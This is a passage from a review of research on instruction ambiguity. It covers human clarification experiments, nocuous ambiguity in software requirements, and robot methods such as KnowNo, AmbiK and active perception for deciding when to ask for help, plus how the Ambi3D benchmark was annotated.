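For the second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. Participants imagined receiving instructions, such as a friend's "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet is a minor mistake, but another scenario involved a serious one, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask, act at once or respond in other ways.

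| Change in the scenario | Change in ratings for asking | Change in ratings for acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to some | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From some uncertainty to more | +0.03 | −7.9 |
| From cheap mistakes to costly ones | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Any uncertainty therefore made people much keener to ask, but more uncertainty made them no keener, even though a random guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare possible actions only if they do. Ratings for acting immediately did fall further with three cabinets, but this may partly be because people had to divide their ratings among more cabinets.

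Higher stakes had a smaller and less certain effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 8.5 points. Uncertainty raised ratings for asking by 18.6 points when the stakes were low and by 21.2 when they were high. If people favoured asking only when a guess was hazardous, uncertainty about a kitchen cabinet should have made little difference. They responded to both factors, which fits the separated view at least as well as the merged one.

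The results give less support to the idea that people multiply the two factors, as in the calculation of expected regret. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that uncertainty would matter most when the stakes were high. The 2.6-point gap is in the predicted direction but small compared with the intervals around the two estimates, which run from about 13 to 24 and from about 16 to 27.

They also built a model in which the probability of asking depends on R, the expected regret of the best available action:

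P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

Here c is the regret at which asking becomes as likely as not, and τ sets how sharply the probability of asking rises around that point. The fitted values averaged 0.18 for c and 3.6 for τ. With an uncertain customer, the estimated regret was about 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one, so the probability of asking was about 62 per cent for the long list and 44 per cent for the short one. The model treats uncertainty and cost as separate quantities, and versions that ignored either one predicted the answers less well.

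However, Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted the model only to the first experiment and left the cabinets and doors for later work. The model also did not capture participants' tendency to pick the kind of drink mentioned last in the scenario.

The scenarios were imaginary, and people may behave differently when a real friend is waiting or a real door is in front of them. The worst mistake in the examples was a broken door, which is much less serious than a death. The experiments also didn't vary the burden of asking. Exploratory analyses suggest that the effects on asking came mainly from instructions that didn't specify which object to use, as with the vial. The effects were less certain for instructions that didn't specify how or when to act.

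Above all, participants rated what they would do, not whether the instruction was ambiguous. Someone might ask about the cabinets just to save a friend some time. A direct test would show people the anaesthetic tray and the tray with two sizes of saline, and have them rate separately how clear the order is and whether they would ask. If stakes are part of what people mean by ambiguity, they should rate the order as less clear for the anaesthetic tray than for the saline tray, even with the same evidence about which vial the surgeon wants.

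## Earlier accounts that judge unclear wording by its effects on readers

Psychologists and software engineers judged unclear wording by its effects on people long before Ding and colleagues wrote about robots. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) studied how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. In one recording, a man asks another how much Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday", which shows that he took the question to be about time. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", they would have had a misunderstanding to clear up.

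Clark and Schaefer argue that people in conversation work at understanding each other until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, add that understanding "can never be perfect", so people have to settle for enough. How much is enough depends partly on what they stand to lose. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, if Don really hates being stood up in public places, he will want strong evidence that Michael has understood him.

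Under the grounding criterion, how well people need to understand each other depends on the stakes, without the stakes being part of what a sentence means. But the criterion relies on conversation, and someone reading a document usually can't ask its author to clarify and may not realise that there is anything to ask.

### Noticed and unnoticed ambiguity

Software requirements documents set out what a new system has to do, but customers, programmers and testers may interpret the same sentence differently. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, 2007) develops a distinction that Chantree and colleagues published in 2006. An ambiguity is nocuous if people read it in different ways, and innocuous if they all read it the same way, however many readings the grammar allows.

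Whether an ambiguity is nocuous therefore depends on who is reading. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) points out that a sentence may be innocuous among customers and programmers who know the field, but become nocuous when it reaches a translator who doesn't.

Chantree considers an ambiguity most dangerous when nobody notices it, because then nobody will rewrite it. Chantree's example is the Tenerife air disaster of 1977, the worst in aviation history. A Dutch pilot said, "We are now at takeoff", which could mean that the plane was taking off or that it was in position on the runway. The pilot and the air traffic controller understood the sentence differently, and probably neither realised that it had another meaning.

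Chantree also describes a case study by the software engineer Erik Kamsties, in which participants turned written requirements into more formal models. They misinterpreted 20 per cent of the known ambiguities and interpreted another 57 per cent correctly, but without noticing the ambiguity.

Perceived ambiguity in linguistics covers only the ambiguities that people notice, whereas nocuous ambiguity also covers those they miss. Readers who notice an ambiguity may be unable to reach the author or may assume the author deliberately left the choice to them, and other readers may not notice it at all.

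### How much agreement is enough

Readers rarely agree completely, so the distinction needs a cut-off. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, worked with 138 phrases that Chantree and colleagues had collected from requirements documents. Each phrase joins two things with a word such as "and", and has a further word or phrase that could apply to both things or only to the nearer one. Seventeen computing professionals chose one of these readings or answered that the phrase was ambiguous. Two of the phrases gave these results:

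| Phrase | Applies to both | Applies to the nearer one only | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "security and privacy requirements" | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| "electrical characteristics and interface" | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The certainty of a reading is the share of judges who chose it. A phrase is nocuous if no reading has a certainty above a chosen threshold, τ. Twelve of the 17 judges thought "security and privacy requirements" meant requirements for both security and privacy, which gives that reading a certainty of 71 per cent. The phrase is therefore innocuous if τ is 60 per cent and nocuous if τ is 80 per cent. "Electrical characteristics and interface" is nocuous at either threshold, because neither reading has a certainty above 24 per cent.

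This rule treats a judge who calls a phrase ambiguous the same as one who chooses the less common reading. Only one judge chose the other reading of "security and privacy requirements", and the phrase falls short of 80 per cent mainly because four judges called it ambiguous. Those four would know to ask the author, but the judge who chose the other reading wouldn't, and is more likely to build the wrong thing. Chantree also tested a version of the rule that covers only unnoticed ambiguity.

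The threshold for acceptable ambiguity depends on the harm a misunderstanding could cause. Yang and colleagues write that documents describing safety-critical systems should try to avoid misunderstandings, while cookbooks could tolerate more ambiguity. Chantree would also be strict about medical notes and instructions for precision instruments. In their 2011 paper, Yang and colleagues accept more ambiguity when programmers build quick prototypes, because the programmers can correct a misunderstanding early. The same reasoning applies to a robot that brings the wrong cup when its user can send the cup back.

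None of them calculates a threshold from the losses, but expected regret suggests a way to do it. Let m be the share of readers who understand a sentence correctly, L the loss from a misreading and c the cost of rewriting the sentence. Rewriting is worthwhile if the average loss from misreadings is greater than its cost:

(1 − m) × L > c

This is the same as m < 1 − c/L, so the threshold should be:

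τ = 1 − c/L

If a misreading in a cookbook is 3 times as bad as having to rewrite the phrase, the threshold is about 67 per cent, and a phrase with a certainty of 71 per cent can stay. If a misreading is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

A panel of 17 is too small to measure agreement that finely, which makes it hard to apply a strict threshold to the documents that most need one. If 5 per cent of all readers would misunderstand a sentence, there is still a 42 per cent chance that 17 judges picked at random would all understand it (0.95^17 ≈ 0.42).

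A single threshold for each kind of document is also crude. A cookbook can leave some ambiguity about garnishes but none about how long to boil kidney beans, which are poisonous when undercooked. A specification for a medical device may include sentences about the colour of a menu, where ambiguity is harmless.

### Predicting disagreement automatically

Surveys are too slow for a long document, so Yang and colleagues trained software to predict how readers would respond. One input is how often people join the same two words in a large collection of English. In "security and privacy requirements", for example, readers are more likely to apply "requirements" to both words if "security and privacy" is a common pair.

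They used the same method on pronouns, with 200 examples and at least 13 judges for each. All the judges agreed on what "it" referred to in "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", but they split seven to six over whether "it" in another sentence referred to "the MANUAL schema" or "the system behavior". Over 60 per cent of the pronouns were nocuous at a threshold of 90 per cent or more, but fewer than eight of the 200 were at a threshold of 40 per cent or less.

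Work on ambiguity caused by sentence structure continues in Seh Wali's (2025) *Syntactic Ambiguity Detection Framework for Software Requirements Specification*, which addresses phrases such as "security and privacy requirements". A language model could also stand in for the panel by interpreting each sentence many times, but agreement among its answers would be weak evidence that people agree, because all the answers would come from one model.

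### When everyone agrees on the dangerous reading

Readers can also agree on a wrong interpretation. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss a requirement that a water tank's pumps shut off if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The example comes from *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, by Parnas, Asmis and Madey.

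The level in the tank changes continually, so the engineers have to decide which figure to compare with 100 metres. It could be the mean, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or the minimum over the past four seconds. The choice makes little difference in still water, but a large one when there are waves. If smooth waves take the level from 99 to 111 metres and back every two seconds, the four readings give:

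| Figure used for the past four seconds | Level | Do the pumps shut off? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 105 m | Yes |
| Median | 105 m | Yes |
| Root mean square | 105.1 m | Yes |
| Minimum | 99 m | No |

According to Kamsties and colleagues, the software engineers didn't notice the ambiguity and assumed the minimum. Under that interpretation, large, rapid waves could let the water become dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Engineers in many other fields would have assumed the root mean square.

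A panel of those software engineers would have agreed completely on what the requirement meant, so it would have counted as innocuous at any agreement threshold. Under the hazardous-guesswork definition, the requirement is ambiguous for an engineer who knows about the waves, because choosing a figure without asking would be dangerous, though an engineer who has never thought about waves would see nothing to ask about.

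The wording may not be ambiguous. In ordinary English, a level that dips to 99 metres every two seconds hasn't remained above 100, so the most literal reading is that the requirement refers to the minimum level. On that reading, the requirement is clear but dangerous, like the order to switch on the soldering iron.

Kamsties and colleagues consider what readers know about the system as well as the language. They define a requirement as ambiguous if it has several interpretations even when the reader knows the context. "Generate a dial tone" is clear in a telephone system for one country but ambiguous in an international one, because national standards conflict. An inspection of one document found 54 ambiguities that depended on this kind of context and only 4 that were purely linguistic.

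### How often surviving ambiguities do damage

The water tank example shows that an unnoticed ambiguity can be dangerous, but not how often one is. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a failed project for damage caused by ambiguity. The project took over 40,000 hours of work instead of the planned 10,000, and ended after testers found more than 100 serious faults. The contractor blamed many of these faults on ambiguous requirements.

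De Bruijn and Dekkers gave a sample of 102 requirements to three professionals, who disagreed about the meaning of 66. A program that analyses grammar found more than one structure for 94, with an average of 33 structures per requirement. Yet de Bruijn and Dekkers also traced the causes of 40 serious faults and found that only one came from ambiguity. The ambiguous requirement was that batches of data be processed within "a reasonable time frame", and making the system fast enough took about 550 hours.

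Part of the explanation is that the contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, and held workshops with the customer to discuss them. Most of these ambiguities had been noticed, and noticed ambiguities are less dangerous. De Bruijn and Dekkers may also have missed a costly ambiguity, because they examined only 40 faults. These included all five that looked likely to involve ambiguity, but the other 35 were chosen at random from 104. If exactly one of those 104 faults had come from a costly ambiguity, they would have missed it about two times in three.

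Ribeiro (2016) raises this objection to random sampling in a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*. Ribeiro instead searched three complete specifications for the kinds of ambiguity that people tend to overlook, such as a plural that could refer to things separately or together. All three came from one company, whose engineers had already inspected them several times, but eighteen ambiguities remained in the 277 pages.

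Ribeiro ranked the ambiguities by how much damage they seemed likely to do, and asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the worst ones. The engineers hadn't noticed any of them, but said their teams had all read them the same way and no expensive damage had resulted. In one case, "this" had five possible referents, but the team still built the process correctly. Another ambiguity affected the maximum size of a data structure, but the situation where it would have mattered never arose.

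The evidence for this encouraging result is thin. The engineers had time to discuss only 4 of the 18 ambiguities, and Ribeiro relied on each chief engineer's account of how the whole team had understood them. The company was known for discussing its requirements thoroughly, which would tend to bring people to the same reading. Teams that work in different countries or don't share a first language might agree less often.

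The results still cast doubt on the value of looking for every ambiguity. Ribeiro and Berry (2020) observe in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* that research on methods for finding ambiguities assumes that finding them is worth the effort.

### Disagreement is not the same as danger

The difference between nocuous ambiguity and hazardous guesswork is easiest to see in symbols. If s(g) is the share of readers who choose reading g, a sentence is nocuous when even the most popular reading has too small a share:

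max s(g) ≤ τ

For hazardous guesswork, let P(g) be the probability that the speaker meant g, and H(g, a) the harm if the speaker meant g and the executor does a. Using the limit on expected harm suggested earlier, h, an instruction calls for a hazardous guess when even the safest way of trying to complete it is too dangerous:

min Σ P(g) × H(g, a) > h

The test for nocuous ambiguity doesn't include harm, though whoever sets τ may take it into account. Chantree explains that people rarely trace a serious mistake to a particular passage, so there is no good way to quantify the damage. In 2011, Yang and colleagues likewise chose not to estimate the effects of different interpretations, although they warned that a small change in interpretation can produce a system that behaves very differently.

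Also, s(g) is not the same as P(g), because the most popular reading may not be the one the writer meant. All the engineers might choose the minimum for the water tank, making s(g) equal to 1 for that reading, even if the customer almost certainly wanted something else.

People can also disagree harmlessly. In "I am going to visit some friends in this town", the last three words could describe the visit or the friends. Readers may disagree about which, but it doesn't matter because both the visit and the friends are in the town. Chantree admits that such a sentence is nocuous under the model, but calls its nocuousness "trivial". The same difficulty arises with two identical clean cups, since people asked which one "the cup" means might well split evenly.

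Chantree reports that in 2004 van Deemter called a phrase "viciously ambiguous" only if no interpretation is much more likely than its rivals and the interpretations differ enough "that the choice matters". This comes close to the hazardous-guesswork definition, although a choice can matter without being dangerous. Chantree objects that it is very hard to tell when the choice matters.

Measuring disagreement can give a warning even when nobody knows about the danger, since panel members can disagree about which vial the surgeon means without knowing what either contains.

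Disagreement between readers can also create danger. Kamsties and colleagues note that parts of a system may fail to work together because their developers understood the same requirement differently. If one part sends a distance in metres and another expects feet, the result could be disastrous, though either unit would have been safe if both developers had used it. Ding and colleagues' definition applies to one executor at a time, so it would cover this case only if the assessor treated the other developer's choice as part of the scene.

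The water tank example requires a different comparison, between what readers understood and what the customer meant. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi make this comparison in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, where they say that an ambiguity occurs when an analyst gives a customer's words a meaning the customer didn't intend, or can't give them any meaning. In 34 practice interviews, their analyst recorded 232 remarks that seemed ambiguous. Asking about such remarks often revealed things the customer knew but hadn't thought to mention.

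This approach can catch a misreading that every engineer shares, as long as someone checks their reading with the customer. But if the customer had never thought about waves either, the tank might still overfill even if the engineers' reading matched the customer's exactly.

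## Definitions by choices in a plan and by a model's confidence

A customer can correct an analyst who misunderstands a remark, but a robot has to decide for itself when to ask for clarification. Roboticists have therefore looked for ways to define ambiguity using quantities a robot can compute, such as the number of choices left open in its plan or its confidence in each choice.

Two orders show how these definitions differ from the hazardous-guesswork definition. A user tells a robot to put the coffee in a mug when a ceramic mug and a glass one are both clean. The user slightly prefers the ceramic mug but would accept either. A surgeon says "Pass me the vial" when the tray holds a vial of herbal extract and a vial of lethal anaesthetic. The hazardous-guesswork definition counts only the surgeon's order as ambiguous.

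### Choices left open in a plan

A simple approach is to count the ways in which a robot could carry out an instruction. Mohan, Mininger and Laird (2016), in *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*, describe Rosie, a robot arm that moves foam blocks around a table with a simulated stove and pantry. Rosie matches the words of an instruction to objects and actions that it knows, which may produce several interpretations. If I is the set of interpretations and A is the set of tasks that Rosie can carry out at that moment, it considers only the tasks in both sets:

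I ∩ A

When a person says "Open it," "it" could refer to any object in view, but Rosie rules out the blocks because only the stove and the pantry can be opened. If one possible task remains, Rosie does it. If several remain, it reasons further or asks a question, and if none remain, it asks the person for an example.

Both orders are ambiguous by this test, because the robot could pick up either mug or either vial. The filter works because people rarely ask for the impossible, but it can be dangerous when it rules out what the person wanted. Suppose the surgeon wants the extract, but a clamp is blocking it. The robot can then only pass the anaesthetic, so Rosie's rule would let it do that without asking.

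*CIRRA* (2026), a household system, uses a similar test. It flags an instruction if an action doesn't match exactly one of the robot's skills, or if the place to do it is missing. The robot then offers the user a short list of interpretations. These checks cover skills and places, so "Bring me the mug from the kitchen" could pass both even if the kitchen has two mugs.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) applies the idea to longer plans. It calls an instruction ambiguous if, in the given surroundings, at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open, and adds that a wrong choice "may lead to undesirable consequences". The word "may" suggests that this is a comment on such choices and not a further condition. If it were a condition, the definition would be closer to one based on hazardous guesswork, although "undesirable" covers disappointment as well as injury.

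Both orders are also ambiguous under this definition, and the dataset includes a version of the coffee order with a ceramic mug and a glass mug. Ivanova and colleagues also ignore earlier conversation. "Put the cup on the kitchen table" counts as ambiguous in a kitchen with several cups, although it would be clear to a robot that had just fetched the ceramic cup.

### Sorting instructions by what the robot should do

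The dataset contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear version and an ambiguous one, with wording as similar as possible. Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous versions by the knowledge that would settle them:

| Class | Share | Example of an open choice | What a good robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | A ceramic or a glass mug for coffee | Always asks |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Chicken or goose eggs, when the user just says "eggs" | Usually doesn't ask |
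| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to use for heating buffalo wings in a microwave | Usually doesn't ask |

The classes rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people who cooperate say what the listener needs to know and leave out the rest. A user who asks for a salad doesn't mention washing the vegetables, but if they want them unwashed, they have to say so.

Ivanova and colleagues reject linguistic categories because these don't show what the robot should do. Whether the robot is unsure about a place or an object, it has to ask, so separating the two doesn't help it decide. A list of categories would also never be complete, since an instruction can leave open the speed, the manner, a temporary location or a final one. The same criticism applies to Ding and colleagues' split between instance, attribute and spatial ambiguity, though their types may still help a robot phrase its question.

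The safety class contains choices that a safety rule can settle, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate. The surgeon's request for a vial is the most dangerous order in the comparison, but it belongs with preferences, as the choice of mug does, because no safety rule can determine which vial the surgeon wants.

As a result, a good robot would normally carry out 58 per cent of the dataset's ambiguous tasks without asking a question, because it already knows enough to choose. Under the hazardous-guesswork definition, a safety task is unambiguous for a robot that knows the relevant rule, and may be ambiguous for one that doesn't. The share of safety tasks in the dataset is a poor guide to how common they are in real kitchens. Annotators chose from up to three ambiguous versions of each task, and were instructed to take the safety version whenever it sounded natural, because safety versions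 were the hardest to collect.

### How KnowNo measures confidence

A robot can also ask when it isn't confident enough in any single action. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. It works in five steps:

1. The researchers collect example tasks with known correct actions.
2. For each task, a language model proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
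3. The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that action's score.
4. The researchers set a cut-off low enough to keep the correct action in a chosen share of the examples.
5. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that reaches the cut-off. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it shows the remaining actions to a person, who chooses.

The fourth step uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Let f(x, y) be the score for action y in task x, and let ε be the failure rate that the user will accept. For each of N example tasks, the researchers calculate how far the score of the correct action falls short of 1:

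κ = 1 − f(x, y)

They put these shortfalls in order and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as q. The robot then keeps the actions in this set:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}

With 400 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 15 per cent, q is the 341st smallest shortfall. If q is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2. When the model scores one vial 0.5 and the other 0.4, both remain and the robot asks the surgeon. When the scores are 0.85 and 0.1, only the first vial remains and the robot passes it without asking. The robot would make the same decisions about the mugs if their scores were the same.

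KnowNo doesn't strictly define when an instruction is ambiguous. It defines when a particular model is too unsure to act on one.

### What the guarantee covers

The advantage of this method is a guarantee about the correct action y:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

When ε is 15 per cent, the robot therefore plans the right action at least 85 per cent of the time, provided the person always chooses correctly when asked. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly more cautiously than in the example above, so that this guarantee holds for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

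The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the examples, that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, and that the robot can physically carry out its plan. It doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate, but the planner asks for help more often with a worse model. In an office kitchen, the planner chose correctly in 87 per cent of tasks with either PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67 per cent of them with PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5. The tasks were equally ambiguous in both cases, so the difference supports Ding and colleagues' objection that confidence reflects the model's internal state.

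The guarantee also counts every error equally, unlike a value-of-information rule. Suppose a robot with a target success rate of 85 per cent receives 90 orders for mugs and 10 for vials. If it gets every mug right and every vial wrong, its success rate is 90 per cent, which exceeds the target.

A stricter target reduces this danger but makes the robot ask more questions about mugs. It also requires more examples, because the calculation gives a usable cut-off only if the target failure rate ε is at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of examples. With 400 examples, the lowest usable target is about one failure in 400. A target of one in 1,000 would require at least 999 examples, and with fewer the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A hospital could calibrate orders for drugs separately, with a stricter target, but it would first have to decide which orders are dangerous.

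Harm is part of the motivation for KnowNo but isn't in its formula. Ren and colleagues' main example is "Place the bowl in the microwave", where one bowl is metal and could start a fire. They also consider harmless choices, such as a Coke or a Sprite for someone who wants a soda. An extension of the method requires the set to include at least one acceptable option, but two acceptable drinks could still both reach the cut-off and lead to a needless question.

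Robotics researchers still use this calibration procedure. For example, *CoFineLLM* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning language models for robot planning, follows it to build sets of possible actions.

### Adding limits on risk

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) reduces needless questions by comparing actions instead of intentions. Suppose a robot is sorting a carrot and can't tell whether the user thinks of one bin as "vegetables" or "produce". The carrot goes in the same bin either way, so the method adds the probabilities of the two intentions and treats them as one option. The robot asks only if the likely intentions call for different actions. It would therefore ask about both the mugs and the vials.

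When a robot sorted household objects such as books, toys and fruit, it needed help in 98 per cent of trials with KnowNo and 87 per cent with the new method, and the success rates were about the same. In a simulation where two vehicles had to share narrow hallways, it needed help in 58 per cent of trials with KnowNo and 27 per cent with the new method. The hallway test involved no instructions, because the robot had to predict which hallway the other driver would choose from the movements of the other vehicle.

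The method also lets the user limit several risks at once. Each risk is an average loss between 0 and 1, so a hospital could in principle give the wrong drug a loss of 1 and the wrong mug 0.002. It could set a separate limit on how often the robot causes serious injury. But in the experiments, Lidard and colleagues calibrated only how often the robot missed the best action and how often it asked for help, and neither measure takes into account how bad a mistake would be.

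### How the scores held up

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo on their kitchen tasks with four models that are now old. A perfect robot would always ask about preferences and would rarely or never ask about anything else. The robot asked for help in these shares of tasks:

| Model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
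| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |

With the GPT models the robot never asked questions, and with the Llama models it asked about half the time regardless of the task. Ivanova and colleagues explain that the models, especially the GPT ones, scored one option much higher than the others, so usually only that option remained. They conclude that such scores are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. Another method, which doesn't need the model's internal probabilities and relies partly on how often the model repeats an answer, was no better at telling the tasks apart. With GPT-4, the robot asked questions on 22 per cent of the clear tasks and 18 per cent of those that depended on preferences.

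KnowNo did much better on its own kitchen tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated that test with GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded 79 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent in the original. But those tasks have one step and three or four objects, while the new ones have about 23 objects on average and plans of about seven steps. The new test may also have put KnowNo at a disadvantage because its prompts offered only options A to D, without the "option not listed here" that lets a person step in when the model has overlooked the right action.

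More recent work also suggests that a model's confidence alone isn't enough. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adds a separate estimate of ambiguity to KnowNo's scores. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, this raised the rank correlation used to judge the scores from 0.336 to 0.426. *CLARA* (2026) reports that, without specific guidance, vision-language models still tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and the results are often far from what the user wanted.

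### Scoring several kinds of ambiguity

Some researchers combine different signs of ambiguity. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, use a language model in five roles to score a surgeon's instruction from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One role examines the instruction step by step. The others look for particular problems:

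- linguistic ambiguity, such as a pronoun with no clear referent
- contextual ambiguity, where the instruction depends on unstated facts about the operation
- procedural ambiguity, such as "slightly" without a distance
- critical ambiguity, where a misunderstanding could endanger the patient

The system then measures how far the instruction is from a typical ambiguous one and from a typical clear one. If μ is the average of the five scores, σ² is their variance and μ_c is the average for calibration examples with label c, the distance is:

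|μ − μ_c| + 0.5σ²

Conformal prediction turns the two distances into a label. The label is "ambiguous" if the instruction fits only the ambiguous group, "clear" if it fits only the clear group, and "uncertain" if it fits both or neither. The robot can ask for clarification when the label is "ambiguous" or "uncertain".

The possible harm therefore affects only one of the five scores, and that score has no special weight. Suppose the critical score is 10 and the other four are 1. The average is only 2.8, but the variance is 16.2, which adds 8.1 to both distances. The instruction then fits neither group well, so it would probably be classed as "uncertain", which is enough to trigger a question. The same would happen if the 10 had come from the linguistic score.

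Davila and colleagues say in their abstract only that accuracy was above 60 per cent. Their detailed results show accuracy on 40 test instructions of 70 per cent with Llama 3.2 and 82.5 per cent with Gemma 3. Gemma 3 caught 17 of the 20 ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 clear ones. Each model caught only three of the five critically ambiguous instructions, though five examples are too few to estimate a rate.

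The examples include the robot's instruments and the type of operation but not the tray's contents, so the system can't tell whether the tray holds one vial or two.

### Looking again before asking

A robot that can see the scene may resolve far more ambiguities. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that compares an instruction with the scene and resolves any ambiguity before the robot acts. In tests on real robots, the model raised the average success rate from 69.6 to 97.1 per cent.

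But a robot must know enough about the scene to ask a useful question. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* separates two causes of ambiguity. If the robot's view is incomplete, it can move its camera and look again. If it can see everything relevant but doesn't know what the user wants, it has to ask. After each new view or reply, a vision-language model decides whether to look, ask or choose an object.

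The paper compares this approach with three alternatives in nine tabletop scenarios involving boxes, books and medicines. Each method had one trial per scenario, so the results show how the methods can fail but not how often:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Choose from the first view | 2 of 9 |
| Ask about one likely object at a time | 7 of 9 |
| Ask the user to choose among the visible objects | 7 of 9 |
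| Look again, then ask if necessary | 9 of 9 |

Both methods that relied on questions failed when the requested medicine was out of view. In one scenario, the user wanted digestive tablets, but the robot could see only other medicines. When it asked whether the user meant a white medicine box, the user said yes and got the wrong medicine. The robot with the movable camera told the user that the tablets weren't in view and found them by searching further.

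Looking again has drawbacks too. The robot needed 16 new views to tell apart two volumes of a book with the same title, while the methods that asked needed only one question. During an operation, asking might well be the better choice.

Even when the robot still has to ask, looking first can make the question clearer. After reading the labels on three boxes, the robot offered the medicines by name, and the user asked for one that treats stomach problems. A robot that hadn't read the labels could only have described the boxes, for example as "the object on the right with a striped side".

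The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition or method | Input | Where the ambiguity lies | Does harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous guesswork (Ding and colleagues) | Scene and instruction | A dangerous guess or a question is necessary | Yes |
| Rosie (Mohan and colleagues) | Scene, instruction and known tasks | Several interpretations are possible to carry out | No |
| *CIRRA* | Instruction, surroundings, skills and locations | An action doesn't match one skill, or a location is missing | No |
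| Choices in a plan (Ivanova and colleagues) | Instruction and list of objects | A step leaves several choices open | Mentioned, but apparently not required |
| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | Text description, instruction, model's scores and example tasks | Several actions reach the model's cut-off | No, all errors count equally |
| Risk limits (Lidard and colleagues) | Observations, predicted intentions and example tasks | Likely intentions call for different actions | Possible in theory, but not in the experiments |
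| Surgical scores (Davila and colleagues) | Instruction, five scores and labelled examples | Wording, context, procedure or safety | As one score in five |
| *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* | Instruction, camera views and user's replies | The view is incomplete or the user's intent is unclear | No |

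## What happened when annotators and models applied the definition

If harm is part of what makes an instruction ambiguous, labels based on the definition should vary with the potential for harm. Ding and colleagues applied their definition in Ambi3D, a benchmark of 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes. Annotators marked 11,601 of the instructions (52.5 per cent) as ambiguous and the other 10,480 as unambiguous. They also recorded the type of ambiguity, but not how much damage a wrong guess could do.

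### Where the instructions came from

The instructions have three sources. Some began as questions that people had written about scanned rooms for an older dataset, ScanQA. GPT-4o turned each question into an order, so "Is there a book on the nightstand?" might become "Pick up the book that is on the nightstand." Human experts wrote others that look ambiguous but aren't, such as orders about "the chair by the window" in a room with many chairs.

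GPT-4o also wrote new instructions from lists of the objects in each room. It was given a separate prompt for each of the four types of ambiguity, and none of the prompts mentioned danger. For instance ambiguity, it had to name a category with several members in the room, such as "cup", without giving a colour, size or location. For attribute ambiguity, it had to use an adjective such as "nice" or "large" that could fit more than one object. For spatial ambiguity, it had to use terms such as "to the left of", and for action ambiguity, verbs such as "handle" and "adjust".

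Twelve annotators with expertise in 3D scenes studied a manual and passed a test before starting. Each instruction went to three of them, who judged it independently. They viewed the room as a cloud of points in MeshLab, a program for displaying 3D scans. Such a scan shows where the couches are, but not what is in a bottle or whether a pan is hot. The annotators would therefore have struggled to judge many hazards even if they had tried.

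### What the unanimity rule removes

Ding and colleagues kept an instruction only if all three annotators gave it the same label. If p is the share of all annotators who would call an instruction ambiguous, the chance that three picked at random agree is:

p³ + (1 − p)³

| Share who would say "ambiguous" | Chance of keeping the instruction | Chance that a kept instruction has the label "ambiguous" |
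|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 97% | Almost 100% |

An instruction that divides people evenly therefore has a one-in-four chance of staying in the benchmark. If it stays, its label is random but looks as certain as any other.

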